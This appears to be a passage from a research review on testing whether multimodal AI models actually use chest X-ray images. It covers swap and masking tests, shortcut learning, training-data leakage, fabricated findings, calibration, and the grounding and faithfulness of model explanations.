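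In a proposed filter called B-Clean, the tester runs every model without images and deletes each question that at least one model answers correctly. The tester then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the filter deleted 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them.

Scores on the filtered questions are hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone, so it tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, and that wording can still mislead a model that has the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

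### Swapping the X-ray

Removing the image is an imperfect test of whether a model uses it, because the result depends on the model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues showed this by replacing every X-ray with the same picture of random noise or the same photograph of a cat. Three multimodal models that otherwise responded to the X-rays then gave only "no" answers, when they answered at all. They kept 25–41% of their correct answers, because "no" was right for those questions. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer most questions when shown the cat because "there is no chest".

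Their main test instead replaces the X-ray with one from another patient and leaves the question unchanged. They tested eight systems that anyone can download: three general-purpose multimodal models, two medical multimodal models, two language models that received only the text, and a trained classifier that received only the image. Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,400 were about findings, and the right answer was "yes" for 650 of these and "no" for 750. Another 452 each asked about a finding that was present and that a radiologist had marked with a box. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray accurately.

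For each finding that a system had judged correctly, Lotfinia and colleagues made two swaps. In the same-label swap, the new X-ray had the same label for that finding, so the answer should stay the same. In the opposite-label swap, the answer should change. They call their measure the swap specificity premium:

premium = share of answers changed by the opposite-label swap − share changed by the same-label swap

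Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" for 100 films with pneumonia. When the tester replaces them with 100 other pneumonia films, the model changes 20 answers. When the tester instead replaces them with 100 films without pneumonia, the model changes 55 answers to "no". The premium is 55 − 20 = 35 percentage points. A model that always answers "yes" has a premium of 0. So does a model that changes 20 answers under either swap, because its changes don't depend on the label.

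| System | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Two text-only models | 0% | 0% | 0 |

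(Some premiums differ slightly from the difference between the columns because a few questions went unanswered after one of the swaps.)

Lotfinia and colleagues divide the eight systems into three categories. The top four use the image, although they repeated about half of their initially correct answers after those answers had become wrong. Mistral is unstable, since its answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. LLaVA-Med and the text-only models do not use the image. Each system fell into the same category on a second set of 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

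An X-ray can still affect a model internally when the model always gives the same answer, as Wienholt and colleagues showed with MedGemma-27B. LLaVA-Med, however, appears to make almost no use of the X-ray. When Lotfinia and colleagues ranked X-rays by the model's probability of "yes", the AUC within each finding was 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Accuracy on the whole question set did not reveal these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma-27B scored 55.3%, more than Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%), both of which received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions about findings that were always present, because it answered "yes" to almost everything. Its advantage disappeared on the questions that require the image, where Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher.

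How much the systems used the image also varied by finding. For pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems that use the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. For collapsed lung tissue, three of the four changed only 2–6%, which suggests that they gave nearly every film the same answer. A model's general ability to use X-rays therefore does not reliably predict how it handles a particular finding.

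The swap test cannot show which part of the picture changed the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement films only on the finding in question, so the patients could also differ in other diseases, in tubes and wires, or in the direction of the X-ray beam. Beam direction can hint at how ill a patient is, because portable machines, which hospitals use for very ill patients, usually send the beam from front to back. When all three films had the same beam direction, the premiums of the four image users were still 16–34 points, so beam direction can't explain the whole effect. The other differences remain possible explanations.

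### Hiding the diseased area

To test whether the models used the relevant part of the film, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area a radiologist had marked. As a control, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table shows how often a correct "yes" became "no".

| System | Marked area hidden | Other area hidden |
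|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding the marked area had a larger effect in every case, so the answers depended at least partly on the disease's location. The effect was stronger than average for pneumonia. The answer changed in 53% of cases for MedGemma, 46% for Gemma and 35% for Qwen.

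An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a film may show the same pneumonia in two places and the mask covered only one box at a time. Many boxes were also inaccurate. One radiologist judged that only 58 of 120 accurately covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that only 47 did. The image-only classifier had the highest premium in the swap test but reacted least to the masks, possibly because it combined evidence from the whole film.

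The two radiologists to whom Lotfinia and colleagues showed the masked films also kept most of their correct answers; one changed 38% and the other 13%. The multimodal models that used the image changed 21–28% on the same films. The radiologists' instructions were to use the rest of the image if a black rectangle covered the relevant area, so their low rates partly reflect good use of the remaining evidence.

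The same two radiologists read 200 unmasked films, half with the finding in question and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The systems' main weakness was false alarms. The systems that used the image answered "yes" for 40–49% of the films without the finding.

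Such comparisons can be misleading without negative cases. On a separate set of 80 films that all had the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes", while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

In this test, the models' stated or internal confidence was not useful for identifying which answers depended on the diseased area. Gemma's mean confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed under the mask and 99.7% for those that stayed the same.

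### What a single fixed question rules out

The Guangzhou tests are less vulnerable to clues in the text than ReXVQA, because each tester asks the same question about every film. Suppose that a model ignores the image and answers "pneumonia" with probability y. Since the text never changes, y is the same for pneumonia films and normal films. The expected sensitivity is y and the expected specificity is 1 − y, so

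balanced accuracy = (y + 1 − y)/2 = 50%

This holds whether the model always says "pneumonia", never says it or answers at random. It holds only if the tester sends each film in a fresh conversation, so that the model cannot use the order of the films or its earlier answers.

Prahallad and Prahallad used equal numbers of both classes, and GPT-4o got 296 of 400 films right with their best prompt. Random guessing would get about 200 right, with a standard deviation of 10, so GPT-4o's score was more than nine standard deviations above chance. In Chetla and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got 612 of 1,000 right, about seven standard deviations above chance. GPT-4o's answers therefore depended on the images. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled every film as pneumonia, so its 50% accuracy is no evidence that its answers depended on the images.

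For a single question, accuracy on a balanced test already gives the expected result of a swap test. An answer that stays the same after a same-label swap, or changes after an opposite-label swap, is correct for the replacement film. The premium therefore equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, as Lotfinia and colleagues point out, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For GPT-4o, with 74% accuracy, swapping films within the Guangzhou set should give a premium of 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, or 48 points. This is higher than Gemma's 30.9 points, but the comparison is weak evidence about the models because the Guangzhou films are easier. The swap test is most useful for benchmarks with many different questions or unequal classes.

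The B-Clean filter would not work on such a test. A model that always gives the same answer when shown no film would be scored correct on one whole class, and the filter would delete that class. If one model always answered "pneumonia" and another always answered "normal", no films would remain.

Further evidence suggests that GPT-4o uses images more than some other models do. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of Italian medical questions in which replacing the image with a blank placeholder lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9%, compared with 2.4–8.5% for three other models. The questions required the image, but the images were not specifically chest X-rays.

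Even a balanced test shows only that something in the image affected the answer. A model might respond to a pale patch in the lung, the child's position or the sharpness of the image, or it might have memorized the image from its training data. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to change or replace particular parts of the image.

### Shortcuts in trained classifiers

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence of shortcuts in pneumonia detection. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had many more seriously ill inpatients,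 and the study's software also labelled Mount Sinai's reports as positive more readily.

With such a large difference, the hospital alone predicts the label well. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. In about 73% of random pairs of one positive and one negative film, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. The program's AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

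A network trained on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined. The AUC fell to 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, because the source of the film no longer helped to predict pneumonia. On the Indiana films, the AUC was 0.815.

This pattern alone does not prove that the network used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues tested it. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5%, but varied how they divided the cases between the hospitals.

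| Share with pneumonia in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks scored higher on held-out films from the same two hospitals and lower on films from Indiana. The network that did worst in Indiana would therefore have scored highest on an ordinary held-out test.

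Neural networks can easily identify the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for over 99.9% of both the NIH and the Mount Sinai films. The metal left or right markers were strong clues, but not the only ones. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

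The same problem can occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues later discovered that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could have improved its predictions by detecting which department an X-ray came from.

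DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined an even more extreme case, in which the positive films came from one source and the negative films from another. Many early COVID-19 classifiers had been trained on a dataset built this way. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the setup with 408 positive films from publications and websites and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain.

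They then altered individual films. Replacing the side marker with one typical of the positive films made the network more likely to predict COVID-19, and the reverse swap made it less likely. These swaps had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, although the patient's position is not a sign of the disease.

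Testing at another hospital reveals only the shortcuts that don't work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in X-rays from new sources. If either is related to the disease at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test.

Treatment can also create this kind of shortcut, since a chest drain on the film predicts pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. Such a network performs worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

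### Shortcuts in the Guangzhou films

The Guangzhou set avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its normal and pneumonia films come from the same hospital and the same age group. Researchers have often lost this advantage by combining the set with other collections. Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel report in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks* that the most common combination in published COVID-19 studies was normal films of Guangzhou children and films of diseased adults.

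They measured the effect by mixing the Guangzhou films with adult films from the RSNA set. When all training films with pneumonia came from one age group and all normal films from the other, the network learned to recognise the age group or some other difference between the collections. On a balanced test, it gave almost every film the diagnosis that its age group had in training. It correctly classified less than 4% of the films in each combination of age and diagnosis missing from its training. In *Batch x-ray*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2026) published a dataset of this kind to illustrate the problem, with pneumonia films of Guangzhou children and normal films of adults.

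With equal numbers of films from all four groups, the same type of network had an AUC of 0.989 on the children's films and 0.770 on the adults'. This agrees with the other evidence that the Guangzhou films are easy to classify, but doesn't explain why. The pneumonias may be unusually easy to see, or the normal and pneumonia films may differ in something besides disease. The hospital might have used different machines or positions for sicker children, as at Mount Sinai. The public dataset doesn't record the machine or department, so outsiders can't check this directly.

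Poor results elsewhere also do not establish that Guangzhou-trained classifiers use shortcuts. Yao and colleagues trained separate networks for Guangzhou and Hainan, so the lower scores in Hainan are not evidence of shortcuts in the Guangzhou networks, although they call the good performance of existing methods on public datasets "spurious". The drop in accuracy that Togunwa and colleagues measured in Nigeria could come from shortcuts, but also from differences in equipment and labelling.

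If image size or shape differs between the two classes, a classifier could use that difference instead of relying on the lungs. TensorFlow's description of a derived dataset lists original dimensions from 384 to 2,916 pixels on one side and from 127 to 2,713 on the other. GPT-4o also receives some of this information, because OpenAI's resizing preserves the image's proportions. OpenAI splits an X-ray of 1,200 by 700 pixels into six squares, but one of 1,200 by 1,000 into only four. Anyone with the files could measure how well width or shape alone predicts the label.

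Finding a shortcut in the dataset would not prove that GPT-4o uses it. A classifier trained on the dataset learns such a shortcut because it helps predict the labels. A model that never trained on the Guangzhou labels has no obvious way to learn, for example, that wide images in that dataset tend to show pneumonia. It may instead use general associations from its training, such as a link between monitoring wires and serious illness, which could raise or lower its accuracy depending on the test. If GPT-4o's training data included the Guangzhou films and labels, it could have learned dataset-specific shortcuts too.

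*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks built to respond only to the sharpness or contrast of a film. They could separate the positive and negative films in COVIDx, the collection on which Gemini 2.0 scored only 45%, but not those in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Gemini called fewer of COVIDx's positive films pneumonia than its negative ones. If Gemini is more likely to call blurred or low-contrast films pneumonia, a difference in sharpness or contrast between the two groups could have caused this reversal. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies may have used different versions of COVIDx.

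There appears to be no published test of whether GPT-4o relies on image shortcuts in the Guangzhou films. A direct test would black out both lungs in all 400 films and leave the rest unchanged. If GPT-4o still labelled more than about 220 correctly, it would be using either something outside the lungs or the outline of the masks. Because the classes are equal in size, a tendency to give the same answer for unfamiliar images would not raise its score above chance. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a related method that classifies only blank background from each image. If a trained classifier scores above chance on these patches, the classes differ in some way unrelated to disease.

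Showing the model only the lungs is a less conclusive test. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from. When they removed everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels, their best network still reached an average F1 score of 99%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Outlines of the organs alone were enough for 89%. Differences in equipment, processing and patients therefore leave traces within the image of the lungs, which cropping doesn't remove.

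The most convincing experiment would add pneumonia to a child's X-ray, or remove it, while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend edited X-rays of this kind for future work. Radiologists would first have to confirm that the edits look real and that the editing software has not introduced a new shortcut.

### Test images in the training data

A model might also answer correctly because it learned the label of a particular film during training. The Guangzhou set has been easy to find for years. Hugging Face's *chest xray* offers all 5,856 images with labels, and a mirror of Kermany's set has "bacteria" or "virus" in the names of the pneumonia files. TensorFlow distributes a version with all 624 test films, but at only 28 by 28 pixels, which loses most of the detail. A company that collects images from the internet could easily have included one of the full-size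 copies, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

GPT-4o's errors limit how much memory can have contributed. If m is the share of films whose labels it remembers, and it guesses on the rest, its accuracy on a balanced test is

accuracy = m + (1 − m)/2

An accuracy of 74% then gives m = 48%, which is an upper limit if the model does at least as well as guessing on the films it does not remember. In the five-model comparison, GPT-4o correctly identified only 18% of the normal films, so it can have remembered and used the labels of at most that share. Memory could still have raised its scores by several points. These limits apply only to the prompts tested, since another prompt might make the model more likely to recall a label.

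Asadi and colleagues report indirect evidence of leakage in other benchmarks. When Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from two benchmarks without the images, its accuracy rose if the prompt named the benchmark. They attribute this to patterns learned from public training questions and leaked test questions. The name could also have helped by indicating what kind of question to expect, so the experiment does not show that the model remembered individual answers.

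If the developers have disclosed the training data, a tester can compare films that were in it with films that were not. This comparison requires a control because the two groups may not be equally difficult. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, an image-only classifier scored 96.4% on marked films that were among its training images and 93.5% on the others. This gap is not clear evidence of memory, because the groups evidently differed in difficulty. The multimodal models that used the image differed by 9–12 points between the same two groups, although their training had nothing to do with this division. On the 1,400 questions with both "yes" and "no" answers, the classifier had a lower balanced accuracy on films it had seen (61.9%) than on the others (66.9%).

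A tester could show a closed model such as GPT-4o an X-ray and ask for the original file name. If the model repeatedly gave the correct patient number, which is not visible in the image, memorization would be the only plausible explanation. A failure would prove little, because the model could have memorized the label without the number.

Another test would be to have a new panel of radiologists re-read the Guangzhou films and pick out those whose published labels they unanimously reject. A model that judges the lungs should mostly agree with the panel on these films. If it mostly agreed with the published labels instead, it would probably have learned them, or at least a shortcut that predicts them.

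The most direct check for leakage would use new films from the same hospital, taken after the model's training ended and kept offline. The same doctors would have to select and label them by the original rules, since a harder selection would also lower the score. To confirm that the old and new sets are equally difficult, the tester could run a classifier trained on neither. If the classifier did equally well on both and GPT-4o did worse on the new films, leakage would be the likely reason.

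## Whether the explanation describes signs that are present

A model that labels an X-ray "pneumonia" can also give a reason, such as a pale area at the base of the right lung. The reason may be false even when the label is right. An explanation is plausible if it reads like something a radiologist would write. It is grounded if the signs it names are present on the X-ray in the stated location. It is faithful if those signs led the model to its answer.

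A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible from the text alone, but also needs the film to judge whether it is grounded. Judging whether it is faithful requires an experiment, because neither the text nor the film shows how the model arrived at its answer.

The table combines the label with the named sign, using invented examples in which a model always answers "pneumonia".

| | The named sign is present | The named sign is absent |
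|---|---|---|
| Right label | The right lung base is consolidated, and the model names consolidation at the right base. | The right lung base is consolidated, but the model names consolidation in the left upper lobe, which is clear. |
| Wrong label | The model correctly describes a pale area at the right base, but the cause is a collapsed lobe. | The lungs are clear, and the model reports a consolidation that does not exist. |

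Both cells in the top row count as correct when accuracy is measured, although a doctor who checked the left upper lobe in the second example would find nothing there. The explanation in any of the four cells may be faithful or unfaithful. In the first cell, the model might have based its label on a monitoring wire and mentioned the consolidation only because that word often accompanies "pneumonia" in reports. In the last, it might have written that there was a consolidation and then predicted the label from that sentence, which would make the explanation faithful even though it is wrong.

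Denials can be ungrounded too. "No consolidation" is a false description of a film that has one.

### Right answers with wrong descriptions

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often right answers came with faulty reasons. GPT-4V, a predecessor of GPT-4o, answered 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. It had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step before choosing an answer. It got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up.

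Physicians then compared each part of GPT-4V's reasoning with the journal's explanation. Of the roughly 169 correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw somewhere in the reasoning, 27.2% had one in the description of the image, and 8.9% had one in the recalled medical knowledge.

The 27.2% is a rough figure. One physician graded each answer, and when a second physician graded the 34 cases in general internal medicine, the kappa for the image descriptions was only 0.47. The physicians who scored highest on the quiz found the most flaws, which suggests that lower-scoring graders missed some. Only 21 of the questions were about lung medicine, so the share for chest X-rays could be quite different.

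### Fabricated and missed findings

*HalluCXR*, from May 2026, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Each model answered three questions about every film: whether there was evidence of one named finding, what findings were visible, and what the differential diagnosis was (the diseases that could explain the image). Software searched the answers for 12 findings, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the results with labels taken from the radiologists' reports. A finding that appeared only in the answer counted as a fabrication, and one that appeared only in the labels counted as an omission.

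Depending on the model, between 61.9% and 82.3% of answers contained at least one such error. GPT-5.1 (71.1%) and Gemini (71.2%) had almost equal rates. GPT-5.1 produced 4,039 fabrications and 1,303 omissions in 2,568 answers, or about three fabrications for every omission.

The six models fabricated common findings most often and missed rare ones most often. Lung opacity had the highest fabrication rate (29.6%), while the models missed 71.2% of pneumothoraces. Some of the opacities counted as fabricated may have been real. If a radiologist wrote "consolidation" and a model described the same pale area as an "opacity", the software could count the opacity as fabricated, depending on how it handled overlapping terms.

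The type of question made a large difference.

| Question | GPT-5.1: answers with an error | GPT-5.1: mean length (characters) | Gemini 3 Flash: answers with an error | Gemini 3 Flash: mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence of one named finding? | 29.8% | 339 | 20.8% | 187 |
| Describe all visible findings | 86.9% | 2,084 | 95.7% | 1,229 |
| Give a differential diagnosis | 96.5% | 2,752 | 97.2% | 1,834 |

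The rates for the differential diagnosis are hard to interpret. A good differential for a pale lung base might list pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue and fluid overload, although usually only one of them is the cause. If the labels contain only pneumonia, keyword matching would count the other two as fabrications. The rates for open descriptions are better evidence of invented findings, because the models had to describe only what was visible.

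Gemini's lower error rate on the yes-or-no question doesn't mean that it recognised findings better. The right answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an error rate of 21%, practically the same as Gemini's. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.1's was 74.2%.

This tendency also affected the results on the 153 films without any positive label, which *HalluCXR* treats as normal. Omissions are impossible on these films, so every error is a fabrication. Gemini fabricated something in 89.1% of its answers and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%. The right answer to the yes-or-no question was always "no" on these films, so a model inclined to answer "yes" gets it wrong. The request for a differential diagnosis can also lead a model to name a disease where there is none. If a model made these two errors on every normal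 film and no others, its rate would be 33%. The two questions therefore cannot fully explain GPT-5.1's rate of 54%, though that rate does not mean it would invent a finding in half of its plain descriptions of healthy lungs.

Answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, while those without averaged 402. The researchers propose using length as a warning sign, since it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.782. Much of this separation arises because longer answers make more statements. If each statement has a 10% chance of being wrong, an answer with three statements has a 27% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 has an 88% chance. Length also varied with the type of question. The AUC was 0.645 among open descriptions and 0.449 among yes-or-no questions, where length gave no useful warning.

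Requiring more models to agree on a finding reduced fabrications but increased omissions, as a stricter decision threshold does. Accepting a finding if any of the six models reported it gave a fabrication rate of 32.9% and an omission rate of 12.4%. When at least three had to agree, the fabrication rate fell to 5.4% but the omission rate rose to 53.0%.

Some of the findings counted as fabricated were probably real disease that the reports left out. The severity ratings are even less certain, because they came from a language model, Gemini, which rated the errors in five models' answers, including its own. It classed 51.9% of the errors on normal films as dangerous, compared with 27.4–43.8% on other films.

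Two of the researchers checked 210 of Gemini's judgements by hand. They found errors in 172 of the answers, and Gemini flagged 171 of these, but it also flagged 34 of the 38 answers in which they found no error. Its F1 was 0.907, while flagging every answer would give 0.900. The keyword software matched the human graders much more closely, with an F1 of 0.959 and a kappa of 0.87, so the error rates above are more trustworthy than the severity ratings.

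### Stated confidence

All three questions in *HalluCXR* also asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers measured how well this matched the share of correct answers with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The method sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |share correct in group b − mean confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model stated 90% confidence in every answer and was right half the time, its ECE would be 0.40.

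GPT-5.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.411. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, had the worst ECE, at 0.725. It stated 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those fully confident answers contained an error.

These numbers partly reflect strict scoring, which counts a list of ten findings as wrong even if nine are right, although 90% confidence would describe that list fairly. It is also unclear what a single percentage for a whole description refers to. The yes-or-no questions avoid both problems, but the published ECEs combine all three types.

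Gemini's ECE of 0.113 looks much better but is odd. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so with errors in 71.2% of its answers, Gemini could have an ECE that low only if its mean confidence was about 40% or less. Perhaps its confidence really was that low, or perhaps the software could extract a confidence value mainly from the short answers, which were right more often.

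Poorly calibrated confidence can still help rank X-rays, as it did for GPT-5.4's answers about fluid in the lungs. But a user who reads "95% confident" under one X-ray can't assume the answer has a 95% chance of being right. Prahallad and Prahallad also recorded GPT-4o's confidence for every X-ray, but published no results for it.

### Fluent denials of a collapsed lung

In their audit, Kale and Bajwa asked each model a yes-or-no question and requested a brief explanation of the answer. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" for all 432 films labelled pneumothorax, and their explanations were good radiology prose. On one such film, Qwen correctly described how a pneumothorax would appear, as a clear space between the lung and the chest wall, but reported none. HuatuoGPT added that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted, a sensible check.

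Both models also correctly answered "no" for the 432 films without a pneumothorax. A reviewer who saw only those films would have found the right label and a true explanation every time. The explanations could therefore seem grounded in the images for half of the test, even if the models had recognised nothing.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple causes. Qwen never answered "yes" on the positive films under any of four prompts, and it missed all 100 positive films they tested at full resolution. When the prompt required a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT detected 79.2% of nodules but only 6.2% of pneumothoraces. Its false alarms for nodules rose by about as much as its detections, so the prompt had made it answer "yes" more often without making it better at recognising nodules. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters detected 19 of the 432 cases.

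Kale and Bajwa then tested whether the information was present inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's internal numbers just before it answered. On the second collection, where radiologists had outlined the air, the probe separated films with and without pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT. The AUC was 0.851 for Lingshu-7B, a model related to both that did detect most cases. They conclude that the two failing models represent the finding internally but suppress it at the output.

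The evidence for suppression is weaker than the word implies. On ChestX-ray14, the probe's AUC was only 0.545 for Qwen and 0.613 for HuatuoGPT, and it fell below 0.5 for both when the positive films had no chest drain, so drains may have provided much of the signal. In the second collection, the radiologists' outlines confirm that air was present, but those films can also show a drain. A probe is also trained on hundreds of labelled films, so its success does not prove that the model could have used the same information for its answer.

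Kale and Bajwa dropped pneumonia from the audit for lack of positive films, so the audit provides no direct evidence about it. The complete failure can't be assumed for pneumonia, since HuatuoGPT detected 64% of infiltrations and Qwen 40%. But correct vocabulary is no evidence of detection for pneumonia either. A model can learn from text that pneumonia causes consolidation and air bronchograms, then affirm or deny these signs whatever the film shows.

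### Naming the right place

An explanation must also give the correct location of a sign. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* tested models from 2024 and counted a description as fully correct only if it got the diagnosis, the location, and the size and number of the lesions right.

Of the 217 films with an abnormality, GPT-4o described the abnormality fully correctly in 26 (12%) and partly correctly in 44, and did not mention it in the other 147. It confused left and right in 21 of the 44 partly correct descriptions. The patient's right side is on the left of a chest film. GPT-4o described the side marker correctly on 68 films, so it evidently did not always name the correct side even when it had read the marker.

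Only one of GPT-4o's 15 descriptions of lobar pneumonia was fully correct. Its main problem was omitting findings, whereas GPT-5.1 mostly fabricated them in *HalluCXR*. The *HalluCXR* prompt asked for all findings, which encourages longer lists, so the prompt may explain part of the difference.

*CheXpercept*, which is more recent (June 2026), has 2,100 films covering seven kinds of lesion, with outlines that six medical experts reviewed. The model must first answer whether a lesion is present, and then whether an outline shown to it needs major correction. Half of the outlines are good and half are deliberately distorted. Later questions cover where the lesion is and how much of the lung it covers.

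Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly classified 92.7% of 300 films for pneumonia, and the published figures imply a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 86%. This is one of the few pneumonia results available for recent models, and it is far above GPT-4o's results on the Guangzhou films. However, the films were probably fairly clear, since the experts kept only lesions whose outlines they could approve and negative films they had confirmed.

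On the same pneumonia films, Gemini judged only 60% of the outlines correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Across all seven lesions, Gemini was right on 57.1% of the outlines and GPT-5.4 on 54.7%. Both models could usually detect a lesion but could hardly tell a good outline from a bad one.

The models often misidentified the lesion's location even with the correct outline drawn on the film. Given three regions, they had to pick every one that contained part of the lesion, or answer "none". GPT-5.4 chose the exact set 58.2% of the time and Gemini 57.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight possible answers. The regions were small, such as the outer part of the right lower zone, so a model could fail this question and still correctly write "right lower lobe" in an ordinary explanation.

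In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and McNamara (2025) asked models to point to the disease without an outline. They laid a grid over X-rays from the CheXlocalize collection, and the models answered with coordinates. Averaged over nine findings, the share located correctly was 49.7% for GPT-5, 39.1% for GPT-4 and 17.7% for MedGemma, compared with 59.9% for an image network built for the task and 80.1% for radiologists. Part of the gap to the radiologists may come from the format, because reading coordinates from a grid is an unusual skill. But given this result and those of *CheXpercept*, it is unwise to assume that a model that correctly answers "pneumonia" has located it in the right part of the lung.

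### Whether the stated signs produced the answer

A model might describe an image accurately without using that description to reach its answer. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested this by editing a model's reasoning. The model first wrote its reasoning about an image and answered a question. A second language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and noted which answer would follow from the edited text. The first model then received the image, the question and the edited reasoning, and answered again. If the reasoning produces the answer, the new answer should be the one that follows from the edit.

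The test used two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with questions about X-rays and scans of the head, chest and abdomen. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 33.3% of cases when the edited text appeared in the prompt under the heading "Evidence", and in 73.5% when it replaced the model's own preceding words. For MedGemma the shares were 55.9% and 61.6%. Edits that changed the side had the least effect in both models.

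The written reasoning influences the answer in most cases, at least in these two models. This is only partly reassuring, because the edited sentence often contradicted the image, and a model that follows its text in such cases will also follow a sign that it has fabricated.

Some systems offer a heatmap instead of a written explanation, with bright colours marking the areas to which the model gave the most attention. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) consider a heatmap faithful only if the model uses the image and the bright areas are the ones whose removal changes the answer. None of the medical models they tested on chest X-rays met both conditions. One of them, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its heatmaps could show almost nothing about how it reached its answers.

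### Why listing features made GPT-4o more accurate

Having GPT-4o list visible features before giving a label raised its accuracy on the Guangzhou films from 64.5% to 74%. Prahallad and Prahallad give "cloudy lung areas" and "clear air spaces" as examples of these features. They did not check any of the lists against the films, so the gain is not evidence that the listed features were present.

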